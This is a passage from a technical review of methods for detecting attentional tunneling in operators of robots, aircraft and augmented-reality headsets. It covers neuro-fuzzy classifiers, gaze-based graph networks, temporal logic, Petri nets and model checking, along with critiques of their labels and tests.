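Accounts differ even on how many people tunneled. By the count given earlier, eight of the 12 control participants persisted with the target. Tessier and Dehais give nine of 13, and an internship report by a member of the team gives nine of 12. In an experiment with about two dozen people, changing even one label can noticeably alter a classifier's results.

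### How a neuro-fuzzy classifier works

In the internship report *Mise en œuvre d'une méthode de Data Mining pour appréhender le comportement*, Thooris (2011) had a computer derive the rules from the recordings. He had nearly 90,000 values to analyze and thought nobody knew enough about tunneling to write reliable rules by hand. He wanted a method with few errors, because a false alarm could trigger a countermeasure that distracted the pilot. He also wanted it to respond quickly and give a graded output.

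Thooris considered three methods. A neural network adjusts the weights of many connections until its outputs match the labels, but the result is hard to interpret. A support vector machine treats each reading as a point in space and finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. It is usually accurate, but its basic output is a yes or a no. He chose the third, a neuro-fuzzy classifier called ANFIS, which is trained like a neural network but consists of fuzzy if-then rules that a person can read.

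ANFIS has five layers. The following example uses two invented rules, and a reading from the invented robot operator in the previous section. At 30 seconds, that operator had looked at three areas in the last 20 seconds and was making 11.4 transitions per minute. Suppose that their heart rate was also 12 beats per minute above its resting level. In the rules, h is the heart rate above resting level and n is the number of areas:

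- Rule A: if heart rate is raised, the person has looked at few areas and switching is low, the output is 0.8 + 0.01h.
- Rule B: if heart rate is near its resting level, the person has looked at many areas and switching is high, the output is 0.3 − 0.03n.

| Layer | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Grade how well the reading fits each condition | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 |
| 2. Multiply the grades to get the rule's strength | 0.24 | 0.04 |
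| 3. Divide by the total strength of all rules | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 4. Multiply this share by the rule's own output | 0.86 × 0.92 = 0.79 | 0.14 × 0.21 = 0.03 |
| 5. Add the results | 0.82 in total | |

In general, if rule i has strength w(i) and output f(i), the classifier's output is

output = Σ w(i) f(i) / Σ w(i)

The classifier would label this reading as tunneling because the output, 0.82, is closer to 1 than to 0. At 42 seconds, the operator has looked at only one area and stopped switching, so the reading might fit Rule A's gaze conditions perfectly and Rule B's not at all. If the heart rate were the same, the output would then be 0.92.

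The operator had looked at the battery only eight seconds before the 30-second reading. The classifier's inputs include how many areas a person has looked at, but not which ones. It can therefore respond to a narrow scan, but it has no direct information about whether the person is neglecting something important.

During training, the computer sets the numbers that were made up for the example. It runs the labeled readings through the rules, compares each output with its label, and adjusts the grades and formulas to reduce the squared difference between the two. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

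With enough epochs, the rules can start to fit peculiarities of the people in the training data. To prevent this, researchers use early stopping. They set aside some data for checking the rules during training. The error on these data usually falls at first and then rises, and the researchers keep the version from the epoch with the lowest error.

### The first trained version

Thooris used four inputs: the person's average heart rate over 20 seconds minus their resting rate, the share of the last ten seconds they spent looking at the video, the area count, and the switching rate.

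He trained the classifier only on readings from after the battery alarm. He labeled control participants as tunneling while they struggled with the robot for control. He labeled people who received the countermeasure as not tunneling, but left out their first ten seconds to give them time to recover. He also removed every case he considered doubtful.

Removing doubtful cases, such as an operator who has half noticed an alarm or is hesitating about what to do, gives the classifier cleaner training examples but makes its task easier than it would be in practice.

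Thooris divided heart rate into three fuzzy categories and each of the other inputs into two, with one rule for each combination, which made 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 rules. If each rule's formula has a constant and one coefficient for each of the four inputs, training has to set 120 numbers for the formulas alone. In his comparison with a support vector machine, he used 398 readings for training and 265 for checking. Readings taken a second apart from the same person are nearly identical, because each area count covers the last 20 seconds, so the training data contained much less information than 398 independent readings would.

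One of his tests shows how easily such a classifier can fit its training data too closely. Adding a fourth category for heart rate raised the training error only from 5.4 to 6.9 percent, but it raised the checking error from 4.0 to 32.6 percent.

He then removed one or two inputs at a time to find out how much they mattered:

| Inputs | Training error | Checking error |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 5.4% | 4.0% |
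| Without share of time on the video | 5.5% | 4.1% |
| Without switching rate | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| Without heart rate | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| Without area count | 20.4% | 44.8% |
| Without share of time on the video or switching rate | 9.3% | 14.4% |

Thooris concluded that every input was worth keeping because removing any of them increased the error. That is true of the training error, but the checking error fell when he removed the switching rate. Removing only the share of time on the video made almost no difference. Removing both inputs made the results worse, probably because they contain similar information, so either can partly replace the other.

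He acknowledged that this version of the method needs many examples and that he did not know how many participants it would take to be confident in the results. He also warned that an output of 0.5 means that the classification is uncertain, not that the person is moderately tunneling, because the classifier was trained only on examples labeled 0 or 1. This matters because he had chosen ANFIS partly to detect different levels of tunneling.

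The detector also could not run during a mission, because the eye-tracking software could not yet identify areas of interest in real time. Thooris suggested finding eye measures that do not need a map of the screen, and in 2012 Regis and colleagues tested some, such as eye velocity.

### The 2014 detector

In 2014, Regis and colleagues used three inputs: heart rate, the area count and the switching rate. They used clustering to find groups of similar readings in the data and made one rule for each group, rather than one for every combination of categories. This reduced the number of rules to five. If each formula has three coefficients and a constant, training has to set only 20 numbers for the formulas, compared with 120 in the earlier version.

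The training set contained data from 13 people, the checking set from five and the test set from four. Dividing the data by person is important because if someone's readings were in both the training and checking sets, a classifier could do well by fitting that person's traits, such as an unusually high heart rate, and then fail with new people.

Training stopped at epoch 38. The error was 2.9 percent on the training data and 8.9 percent on the checking data. These percentages measure how far the outputs were from the labels, so an output of 0.8 for a reading labeled 1 adds to the error even though it rounds to the correct answer. After Regis and colleagues rounded the outputs to 0 or 1, the error was 1.1 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for a support vector machine.

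That difference is too small to show that the neuro-fuzzy method is more accurate. In a set of 500 readings, it would amount to four readings. Thooris had earlier found a small advantage for the neuro-fuzzy method too, with his best version classifying all 265 checking readings correctly and the best support vector machine classifying 259. But he had tried eight shapes for the fuzzy categories and left most of the support vector machine's settings at their defaults. A better reason to choose the neuro-fuzzy method is that people can read its rules and object to them.

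The area count was again the most important input. Removing it raised the checking error from 8.9 to 21.2 percent, while removing heart rate raised it to 11.8 percent. Heart rate helped a little, but measuring it requires attaching electrodes to the operator. With only five people in the checking set, one person with an unusual heart rate could account for much of this benefit.

The checking error is probably somewhat too low, because data from the same five people determined when training stopped, and training could have stopped at an epoch that suited them by chance. This bias is greater in Thooris's figures, since he also used the checking error to choose the shape and number of the fuzzy categories. The four test participants provide a fairer check because their data had no influence on training. But with so few people, even a detector that classified all four correctly could plausibly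 have a true success rate as low as 40 percent with new people.

Regis and colleagues also swap the usual names of the two kinds of error, which matters when comparing their results with those of other detectors. A type I error is normally a false alarm, such as classifying an attentive person as tunneling, and a type II error is a miss.

### Tunneling or steering?

The most serious doubt about the detector concerns its labels. The examples of tunneling came from people who were still trying to steer the robot toward the target, while the examples without tunneling came from people who had seen the countermeasure and let the robot drive itself home. The two groups therefore differed in what they were doing as well as in their attention.

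Steering by video could by itself narrow a person's gaze and raise their heart rate, which is the whole pattern the classifier uses. A record of whether the person was pushing the joystick might have reproduced most of the labels without an eye tracker or electrodes.

Thooris ran his classifier over the whole mission, including the stages before the alarm, which he had not used for training. He shows the output for three people. For the first two, one from the control group and one who received the countermeasure, the output rose while they were steering, before the alarm appeared. It then stayed at 1 until the end for the control participant and fell almost to zero for the other.

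The third person had no countermeasure but noticed the problem unaided, and Thooris had not used their data for training. The classifier's output for this person also fell after the alarm, though more slowly, which Thooris interpreted as a sign that they had more difficulty realizing what was wrong. This suggests that the classifier was not just detecting the countermeasure's effect on the screen. But this person had also stopped competing with the robot, so one would expect the same fall from a classifier that detected steering.

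The rise before the alarm could be interpreted more favorably, as an early sign of tunneling. Thooris thought that people were concentrating so hard on steering that they forgot about possible alarms, and he wanted to detect this in advance. Someone whose attention has narrowed that much is at risk before anything goes wrong, and an early warning would be more useful than a late one. This interpretation could also fit Wickens's definition, which does not require an alarm to have appeared.

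However, the mission required concentrating on the video at that stage. A detector that triggered the countermeasure whenever its output was high could have blanked the video while someone was steering correctly near an obstacle.

The recordings could help decide between these interpretations. If the detector's output just before the alarm was clearly higher for the eight control participants who missed it than for the four who noticed it, the detector would be measuring something that affects whether people notice alarms. If the output was equally high for everyone, the detector would probably be measuring the demands of steering. With 12 people, only a large difference would be convincing.

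A new experiment could separate steering from tunneling more directly. It would need people who steer while still noticing events elsewhere, and people who fixate on something while the robot drives itself. A useful detector should give a low output in the first case and a high output in the second.

Another possible remedy is to give the detector information about the machine. Tessier and Dehais propose estimating the states of the robot, the operator and the interaction between them. A system could then ignore a narrow scan during normal steering and respond to it only when the operator's commands conflicted with the robot's automatic return to base. This would remove many of the false alarms, but most of the detection might then come from a simple check for conflicting commands.

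### Using behavior at the interface

A detector that needs an eye tracker and electrodes is hard to install at an ordinary workstation. Kortschot and Jamieson (2020), in *Classification of Attentional Tunneling Through Behavioral Indices*, instead classified tunneling from people's behavior at the interface. Many computer systems can already log actions such as clicks, keystrokes and window changes. With these logs, the operator doesn't have to wear anything, and there is no need to decide which side of a border a gaze sample fell on.

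Data on interface behavior may be sparse when people supervise automation. A person watching a reliable system may not touch anything for several minutes, whether they are scanning every display or staring at one. The Eastern 401 crew spent much of their last four minutes handling a light fitting and talking, which a log of cockpit controls would largely have missed. Interface behavior is probably more informative when people have to open windows, select items or answer messages to do their work.

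Labels can be circular here too if researchers define tunneling as neglect of a secondary task and then include activity on that task in the classifier's inputs. The robot experiment has a similar weakness because its labels depend on whether people kept steering.

### Predicting awareness before anything happens

In *Will You Be Aware?*, Qu, Hu and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this problem by using only gaze data from before an unexpected event, when everyone was doing the same task. They studied augmented reality, in which a headset adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real world. Their model predicts situation awareness, which is broader than tunneling, but they were concerned that people might focus on the graphics and miss what was happening around them.

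Participants performed chest compressions on a mannequin. The headset showed two rings and a colored disk above the wrist to guide the depth of the compressions, a gauge for their speed, and a timer. The researchers also told participants to monitor the victim and the surroundings. At a random time 30 to 40 seconds into a trial, the mannequin either began to bleed through its shirt or vomited a foamy liquid. As soon as the participant reacted, or after five seconds without a reaction, the headset blocked their view and they answered questions.

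Qu and colleagues labeled a participant's awareness as good only if the participant perceived the incident, understood it and made a sensible decision that matched their actions. They allowed for differences in medical knowledge, so stopping to wait for professional help could count as sensible. They labeled one trial as poor because the participant saw "blood" but did not know what had happened and continued the compressions.

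The researchers analyzed 60 trials from 30 people, after excluding six others because of data problems. Awareness was good in 36 trials and poor in 24. In 19 of the poor trials, the person failed to perceive the incident correctly. In the other five, they perceived it but failed to understand it or respond sensibly.

In another trial, a virtual ambulance approached with its siren on, and only one of the original 36 participants tried to find it. Most of the others thought the siren meant that the trial was over, so Qu and colleagues left these trials out of the analysis. Counting responses alone would have given a very high failure rate, even though most participants had heard the siren.

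In the 21 seconds before an incident, people who went on to show good awareness made larger and faster eye movements. They also spent about 19 percentage points less of their fixation time on the graphics, after adjusting for trial order. However, their individual fixations on the graphics tended to be longer relative to their other fixations. A detector that treated every long fixation on a display as a warning sign could therefore have flagged these people by mistake.

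To predict awareness, Qu and colleagues divided the 21 seconds into overlapping seven-second windows. They represented each window as a graph, a network of points joined by lines. Each point was a fixation, with information about its direction and duration, the position of the eyes, and whether the person was looking at a graphic. Lines joined fixations that followed one another or were close together on the mannequin.

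The model, FixGraphPool, is a neural network for graphs. It updates each fixation with information from the fixations joined to it, then merges pairs of fixations to make a smaller graph. After doing this three times, it combines the results into one prediction for the window.

They trained and tested the model five times, each time testing it on people who were not in the training data. These are the average results for some of the models they compared:

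| Model | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| FixGraphPool | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 70.2% |
| Neural network using a series of gaze samples | 74.5% | 67.5% |
| Random forest | 70.3% | 59.9% |

The F1 score combines precision, the share of warnings that are correct, with recall, the share of poor-awareness windows that the model finds. FixGraphPool's precision was 79.2 percent and its recall was 84.5 percent. Its F1 score was 81.0 percent, according to the paper's abstract. A model that always predicted good awareness would have been right for about 58 percent of the windows.

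Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, did better than the neural network that used a series of gaze samples. With so few people, summarizing the data as fixations seems to have been more useful than giving a complex model more detail. The small neuro-fuzzy classifier of 2014 was a reasonable choice for the same reason.

The 83 percent accuracy in the augmented reality study and the 1.1 percent error of the robot detector should not be used to rank the methods, because the tasks were different. Qu and colleagues predicted whether someone would notice and handle an event that had not happened yet, while Regis and colleagues separated people who were already behaving differently. The labels in the augmented reality study also came from people's answers and actions, not from gaze, which was the model's input.

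The model may still be recognizing certain kinds of people more than moments of poor attention. Differences between individuals accounted for 51 percent of the variance in awareness. Participants' experience with resuscitation ranged from no hands-on practice (nine people) to instructor certification (two people). More experienced people might need the graphics less and recognize vomiting sooner. A model that detected experience could then predict awareness fairly well, but it would not show when a particular person's attention had narrowed. Detecting that would require several trials per person, some with good awareness and some with poor.

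More trials would create another problem, because participants' awareness improved during the experiment. By a second or third trial, they had probably learned to expect that something would go wrong.

The 900 windows represented only 60 outcomes, because each trial supplied 15 overlapping windows with the same label. Results varied considerably between the five tests, each of which involved about six people. The standard deviation was 12.7 percentage points for precision and 14.4 for recall.

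Parts of the model are specific to this task. Fixations on the mannequin count as close if they are less than 6.5 centimeters apart, the radius of the larger ring in the depth display, and the calculation also uses the mannequin's height. Qu and colleagues suggest other ways to measure distance in other tasks, and say that the model still needs testing with different applications and groups of people.

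## Detecting neglect and conflict with explicit logic

A classifier reproduces errors in its training labels, and in the robot experiment nobody can be sure who was already tunneling before the alarm. With explicit logic, an analyst states directly what counts as neglect and needs no labeled examples. Researchers have applied this approach to recordings of people's gaze and to models of a machine and its operator. A program can search these models for problems before anyone uses the real system.

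### Temporal logic over a finite record

Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic to check that programs behave correctly. It describes a sequence of states, called a trace. In each state, a simple statement such as "the pilot is looking at the altimeter" is either true or false. Three operators extend these statements over time:

- G p, or "always p", is true if p holds in every state from now to the end of the trace.
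- F p, or "eventually p", is true if p holds now or in at least one later state.
- p U q, or "p until q", is true if q holds at some point and p holds in every state before that.

The sign ¬ means "not", and ∧ means "and". Suppose a pilot looks at the runway, the altimeter, the runway, the airspeed indicator and the runway again, and each look is one state:

| Formula | Meaning | True? |
|---|---|---|
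| F altimeter | The pilot looks at the altimeter at some point | Yes |
| G ¬attitude | The pilot never looks at the attitude indicator | Yes |
| ¬airspeed U altimeter | The pilot looks at the altimeter, and not at the airspeed indicator before that | Yes |
| ¬airspeed U attitude | The pilot looks at the attitude indicator, and not at the airspeed indicator before that | No |

The original logic describes runs that never end, such as those of an operating system. Gaze recordings are finite, so researchers use a version called LTLf, in which "eventually" (written F) means before the end of the recording. A pilot who first looks at the attitude indicator one second after the recording ends fails the test "F attitude".

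The meaning of a formula depends on the length of the record. G ¬altimeter, which means that the pilot never looks at the altimeter during the record, is unremarkable over five seconds of steady cruise but alarming over four minutes. The basic logic also does not measure time, so a half-second glance and a 20-second stare each count as one state unless the analyst adds symbols for duration.

### Learning a formula from pilots' gaze

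Lyu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALIO*, had a computer find formulas of this kind in gaze data. They wanted to detect when a pilot was out of the loop, which is a broader condition than tunneling, and to be able to explain each detection to the pilot. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the view from the pilot's seat into areas of interest. The study used six: the attitude indicator, the altimeter, the airspeed indicator, the vertical speed indicator, the aircraft's nose and the view outside.
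2. Turn each dwell into two symbols, one for the area and one for the length of the dwell. There are five levels of length, the lowest being under 100 milliseconds.
3. Cut the sequence into windows of roughly equal length without splitting a dwell. If the target is 20 seconds and the dwells so far add up to 18, a further dwell of five seconds goes into the next window, because 18 is closer to 20 than 23 is.
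4. Label each window as in or out of the loop.
5. Turn each window into a graph in which every dwell is a point and lines join consecutive dwells. Then train a graph neural network to tell the two labels apart.
6. Read a formula out of the trained network by finding the conditions that contribute most to its decisions.
7. Use the formula to classify windows that played no part in the training.

The 26 participants flew a Cessna 172 simulator. Four had a few hours' experience with it and the rest were novices. Lyu and colleagues analyzed data from only 21 of them, because the eye tracker had lost track of the other five participants' eyes too often. Each person made two flights of about 42 minutes. On one, the autopilot flew throughout, and the researchers labeled the last two minutes as out of the loop. On the other, the participant took over from the autopilot for two short intervals, which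 the researchers labeled as in the loop.

Lyu and colleagues tried 14 window lengths, from 10 to 75 seconds, and four ways of dividing dwells by length. For each of the 56 combinations they split the data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, which made 560 rounds. Every round could have produced a different formula, but only three ever appeared:

| Formula | Meaning | Rounds | Window lengths | Average F1 |
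|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬att | Never looks at the attitude indicator | 279 | 10 to 55 s, mostly up to 30 s | 0.79 |
| G ¬alt | Never looks at the altimeter | 237 | 35 to 70 s | 0.79 |
| G ¬vsp | Never looks at the vertical speed indicator | 44 | Over 55 s | 0.82 |

The F1 score, averaged over ten rounds, ranged from 0.769 to 0.815, depending on the window length and the method of dividing dwells. For comparison, a rule that labeled every window "out of the loop" would score 0.67 if half the windows had that label, and less if fewer did.

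Lyu and colleagues also trained seven standard classifiers on the same windows. With windows longer than 30 seconds, five of them had higher F1 scores than VALIO. The best was a gradient-boosted set of decision trees, which reached an F1 score of 0.849 with 55-second windows. It found 96 percent of the out-of-the-loop windows, and 76 percent of its warnings were correct. With shorter windows, VALIO did better than all seven, which matters for a detector that has to respond quickly.

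An example with invented numbers shows why the formula changed with the window length. Suppose that people look at the attitude indicator at random times, every five seconds on average when flying by hand and every 60 seconds when watching the autopilot. In a 10-second window, 14 percent of the hand fliers and 85 percent of the watchers will not look at it. In a 60-second window, those shares fall to almost zero and 37 percent. The formula would then raise hardly any false alarms but miss most of the cases it was meant to find, so an instrument that watchers look at even less often becomes a better test.

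A formula like G ¬alt has a practical advantage over most classifiers because it translates directly into advice, which could be a warning to the pilot to look at the altimeter. Anyone can also see what the rule does and think of situations in which it would be wrong.

However, the formulas use very little of the logic. None of them includes the order of looks or dwell length, although Lyu and colleagues devised the five levels to include dwell length. The way they divided dwells also made no significant difference to the results. Each formula checks whether the number of looks at one instrument is zero, which a program could do without temporal logic or a neural network.

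The labels are a more serious problem. The windows labeled as in the loop all came from hand flying, which requires frequent looks at the attitude indicator to keep the wings level, while the rest came from flights on autopilot, which doesn't require them. The formulas may therefore be detecting whether the autopilot was on, which can be read directly from its switch. Lyu and colleagues relied on earlier research for the claim that more than 20 minutes of automation puts people out of the loop. They did not test whether participants who ignored the altimeter were slower to notice a failure.

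A fairer test would keep the autopilot on for everyone, introduce a failure, and compare the gaze of people who noticed it with the gaze of those who did not. Even then, G ¬alt would not distinguish a pilot who was staring at another display from one who was asleep, because both would satisfy it.

### A formula for tunneling

An analyst could write a formula that comes closer to tunneling by including the state of the machine. In the robot experiment, a reasonable sign of tunneling is that the battery alarm is active and the operator looks at none of the three areas that show it, which are the battery icon, the control mode and the mission stage:

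G (alarm ∧ ¬battery ∧ ¬mode ∧ ¬stage)

The program checks this formula over a short moving window. In the invented trace below, each step lasts two seconds and the window covers four steps, or eight seconds.

| Step | Alarm | Operator looks at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Video |
| 2 | Off | Battery |
| 3 | On | Video |
| 4 | On | Map |
| 5 | On | Video |
| 6 | On | Video |
| 7 | On | Battery |
| 8 | On | Video |

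The formula is false for steps 1 to 4 and 2 to 5, because the alarm was off at the start of both windows. It is true for steps 3 to 6, so the program would report neglect at the end of step 6. It is false again for steps 4 to 7 and 5 to 8, because the operator looked at the battery at step 7. The look at the map makes no difference, since the map does not show the alarm.

Small differences in wording can change the result. It might seem simpler to check the whole trace at once for a moment when the alarm is on and the operator never looks at the three areas again:

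F (alarm ∧ G (¬battery ∧ ¬mode ∧ ¬stage))

This formula is true of the trace above, even though the operator did look at the battery, because the record ends at step 8 with the alarm still on and the operator back at the video. It would wrongly flag neglect in nearly everyone who checked an alarm and then returned to work. To avoid this, an analyst can use a fixed window, or a timed version of the logic that can express "within eight seconds of the start of the alarm".

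The choice of symbols also affects what a formula can detect. The altitude alert on Eastern 401 was a chime that lasted half a second, so a formula that required an active alarm for eight seconds would never have been true. The analyst would need a symbol for the underlying condition, that the aircraft was more than 250 feet from its selected altitude.

This kind of rule cannot be true before the alarm, so it avoids the main doubt about the neuro-fuzzy detector, whose output rose while people were steering correctly. For the same reason, it gives no early warning. Like other gaze-based tests, it cannot show whether operators took in what they looked at. The eight-second limit is still a judgment about how long is too long, but the analyst has to state it openly.

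### Petri nets and hidden changes of mode

A formula about gaze applies once the machine has done something the operator should notice. Petri nets can help find such moments in advance by showing where a machine can change its behavior without the operator knowing.

A Petri net consists of places, usually drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as bars, with arrows between them. A place stands for a condition, such as "altitude hold is on", and a token in it means the condition currently holds. A transition stands for an event. It can fire only if each place with an arrow leading to the transition contains enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places the transition's outgoing arrows point to. If no transition can fire, the net is in deadlock. A transition that can never fire again is dead, even if the rest of the net still works.

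The loss of altitude hold on Eastern 401 makes a small example, although the real system was more complicated. The net has four places. A-on and A-off represent what the autopilot is doing, while P-on and P-off represent what the pilot believes it is doing. There are three transitions:

| Transition | Needs tokens in | Puts tokens in |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot switches altitude hold off | A-on and P-on | A-off and P-off |
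| Pilot switches altitude hold on | A-off and P-off | A-on and P-on |
| Pilot bumps the control wheel unawares | A-on | A-off |

At the start, A-on and P-on each hold a token. If the pilot uses the switch, both tokens move, so his belief still matches reality. If he bumps the wheel, only the autopilot's token moves, which leaves tokens in A-off and P-on. No transition can then fire, because the bump and the switching-off both need a token in A-on, and the switching-on needs one in P-off. The pilot believes altitude hold is still on, so he does not turn it back on.

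A human reader can tell from their meanings that A-off and P-on contradict each other, but a program cannot detect the contradiction unless someone encodes it. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais argue in *What the heck is it doing?* that an analyst could hardly list every possible contradiction in a large system. Looking for deadlocks avoids the need for such a list, because a program can find blocked transitions from the structure of the net alone.

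They suggest two ways to repair such a design. The first is to remove the hidden transition, so that the mode can change only by an action both sides register. The second is to inform the pilot, which in the example would mean adding a transition that moves the pilot's token from P-on to P-off after the bump. The pilot could then switch altitude hold back on. This second repair is less certain than it seems, because the pilot may not take in the information.

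Pizziol and colleagues developed the idea from two real cases. In one, which Palmer reported in 1995, the pilot of an MD-88 had set a target altitude, and the autopilot was armed to level off there. Near the target, the autopilot switched to the mode that levels the aircraft, which disarmed the altitude-capture function. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which canceled the leveling mode as well. When the aircraft reached the target, neither was active to stop the climb, and the pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

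The other case involved Ressac, an unmanned helicopter belonging to the French aerospace laboratory Onera. In July 2011 it was flying itself toward the first of three waypoints when rain started, and a safety pilot took over to land it. On the way he happened to fly over the waypoint, so the software recorded that part of the mission as complete. It sent the operators a message, but this had no effect on their procedure, which was suspended while the safety pilot had control. When the rain stopped and he handed control back, the helicopter set off for the second waypoint. The operators expected it to head for the first one and began to panic. Neither they nor the dozen or so other team members present worked out what it was doing.

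Neither case is evidence of tunneling by itself, since a person can misunderstand a machine while looking at all the right displays. Tessier and Dehais describe a cycle that links conflict and tunneling. An unexpected change of plan puts the operator in conflict with the machine, and trying to resolve it narrows the operator's attention. The operator then misses the information that would explain the change, so the conflict continues. The robot experiment fits this account, because the robot tried to return home while the participants who persisted kept taking back control.

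### Trying the predicted conflicts on pilots

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, tested whether conflicts found in a net would trouble real pilots. They designed an autopilot with features borrowed from several existing ones, modeled it as a Petri net, and looked for transitions that a hidden change of mode would make dead. They found three such changes:

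- The aircraft is flying level and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed. The autopilot starts to climb at 1,000 feet per minute in order to slow down.
- The aircraft briefly exceeds its maximum speed, and the autopilot disconnects. The overspeed alarm suppresses the sound that normally announces a disconnection.
- The aircraft is descending and comes within 5 knots of its maximum speed. The autopilot should climb, but the selected altitude is below the aircraft, so it levels off instead.

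Ten general aviation pilots with 55 to 12,000 hours of experience then flew a 15-minute scenario in a moving simulator. The researchers had told them that abnormal situations would occur, taught them how the autopilot worked until they could repeat the explanation, and had them practice recovering from all three conflicts. The scenario included an air traffic instruction to level off below another aircraft, a gust that caused a brief overspeed just before a target altitude, and an instruction to speed up during a descent.

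| Hidden change | Pilots who met it | Noticed a problem | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs instead of flying level | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Autopilot disconnects | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levels off instead of descending | 9 | 8 | 1 |

One pilot avoided the first conflict by anticipating it and slowing down. Eight of the other nine climbed toward the aircraft above them. The researchers recorded a reaction from one of the eight at the time, but in the debriefing all eight said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the climb. They said that their workload was high just after takeoff and that they had been concentrating on entering the controller's instructions into the autopilot panel. This sounds like tunneling, but the evidence is the pilots' recollection, with no eye tracking to support it.

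The second conflict produced almost the opposite result. The pilots were watching the altimeter because they were nearing their target altitude, so they saw it pass the target. But half of them took at least 18 seconds to make a relevant response, even though they could fix the problem by pressing one button.

In the third conflict, most pilots saw that something was wrong, but only one said he had understood the autopilot's behavior. The others thought it had failed. For cases like this, Pizziol and colleagues suggest a message explaining that the aircraft leveled off because its speed was too high and the selected vertical speed was inconsistent.

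In the net, each of the three conflicts is a change in the autopilot that does not move the pilot's token. The pilots missed one, caught another and misunderstood the third. The analysis finds situations that can lead to tunneling or confusion, but it cannot predict how the pilot will respond because it does not observe the pilot.

It also depends on what the modelers assume about the pilot. Each of the three changes produced some signal on the displays, but Pizziol and colleagues modeled the changes as hidden because they assumed that pilots would not perceive the signals. In the second case, all ten pilots discovered the problem anyway. Pizziol and colleagues write that their approach gives no false positives, but this is true only in the sense that each conflict it finds could go unresolved. They do not claim that it finds every conflict.

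The experiment was not a strong test of the method. The researchers acknowledge that all the pilots met the conflicts in the same order and at different levels of workload. The experiment also did not compare these conflicts with mode changes that the analysis had cleared as safe, so it cannot show whether dead transitions identify dangerous changes better than an experienced pilot reading the autopilot's manual would.

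### Following a conflict as it develops

Researchers have also proposed running a Petri net during a flight. In *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots*, Dehais, Goudou and colleagues (2005) designed such a system as part of the GHOST pilot assistant. One of their starting points was a real incident in which an overspeed warning masked the sound of the autopilot disconnecting. The crew dealt with the overspeed but did not notice that the autopilot was off.

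The system keeps many slightly different estimates of the aircraft's speed, altitude and heading, along with a record of settings such as the landing gear and the autopilot mode. From these it predicts which states could come next under the correct procedure, then discards the predictions that do not match new measurements. When the autopilot disconnects or changes mode by itself, a timer starts. The system reports a conflict in either of two circumstances:

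- The timer runs out while the crew have still not completed the procedure, for example by re-engaging the autopilot after an overspeed.
- The autopilot's actual settings match none of the predicted ones. This could happen if the crew re-engage it after passing their target altitude, which makes it continue the climb.

This method uses evidence of what a particular crew has done and failed to do, which the analysis of a design does not. It needs no eye tracker. But a missing action is ambiguous, since a pilot may have decided to fly by hand for a while. Dehais and colleagues described their design but had not yet tried it with pilots.

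In 2014, Pizziol and colleagues outlined a way to represent uncertainty about what the pilot knows. After each message from the autopilot, the model would consider several possibilities: the pilot noticed the message, missed it, or misread it. If the pilot later seemed to make a mistake, the model would search for a message that, if missed, would make the action sensible.

The power reductions on Eastern 401 illustrate how this might work. They made sense only if the crew thought altitude hold was on, so a program that reasoned this way could have inferred that belief from the throttle movements alone, more than two minutes before impact. Pizziol and colleagues were still developing the model and had not tested it in real time.

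### Model checking and human attention

Checking a formula against a gaze recording covers a few seconds of one person's behavior. In model checking, a program instead explores every state that a model of a system can reach and reports whether any violates a stated requirement. If one does, the program usually also shows the steps that lead to it.

To detect attention problems with explicit logic, an analyst has to model the person too. Rushby, Crow and Palmer did so for the MD-88 by modeling what the pilot believed about the autopilot, and their method could predict the conflict. Pizziol and colleagues object that this requires assumptions about the pilot's mental model. Their own nets require fewer assumptions, but the analyst must still assume that the pilot understands the autopilot's logic.

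Broccia (2019) built a formal model of a person dividing attention between several tasks, at least one of which is critical to safety. Each task attracts attention in proportion to the mental load it imposes, how critical it is, and how long the person has ignored it. The model also includes a limited working memory. Broccia implemented it in Real-Time Maude, a language for analyzing systems in which timing matters, and compared it with data from an experiment with real users.

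One application of this approach models a driver entering a destination into a navigation system. In one version, the driver types 13 characters and picks from a short list. In the other, the driver types only four but has to search a longer list. The model checker searched for any sequence of events in which the driver ignored the road for more than six seconds. It found one only in the second version, where the driver typed the last two characters and searched the list without attending to the road in between. Fewer keystrokes therefore made the design worse, because the driver has many chances to look up while typing but none while searching the list.

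That conclusion depends on the model's rule that a person finishes each small step before switching. Real drivers can look up halfway through a list, though they may not do so often enough. The durations and difficulties in the example were also plausible guesses rather than measurements. The two designs still need to be tested with drivers, and the result is a good reason to do so.

The model is also limited as an account of tunneling because it makes a task more attractive the longer it waits, so neglect tends to correct itself once the current step is over. In tunneling, that correction fails or comes too late. The model is better suited to finding tasks that would keep even a normally attentive person away from other tasks for too long.

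Other researchers leave attention out of the model and look directly at the errors that people might make. In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human-automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) automatically add erroneous actions to a description of how an operator should perform a task. A model checker then determines whether any of these actions could lead to a dangerous state. In a case study of a radiation therapy machine, one of the generated errors revealed a potential problem, which they prevented by changing the design.

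Later versions generate errors in other ways. In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass produced errors by having the modeled operator misapply knowledge about when to do something. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser used a taxonomy that classifies errors by where they depart from the task description.

These methods do not estimate how likely an error is or whether tunneling would cause it. In the model, a skipped check has the same consequences whether the operator was fixated, tired or badly trained. The results are therefore useful for deciding what a detector should watch. If a model checker finds that skipping one look at a display can lead to disaster while skipping another is harmless, the first look should have a formula with a short time limit, and the second may not need one.

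## Judging whether a detector can be relied on

A reported accuracy describes how well a detector did on one set of recordings. The detector may do much worse in a real cockpit or control room, where tunneling is probably rarer, the people and displays are different, and the sensors work less reliably. An assessor can find many of these problems by checking how the researchers tested the detector, starting with how much tunneling their test data contained.

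### How often the alarms would be right

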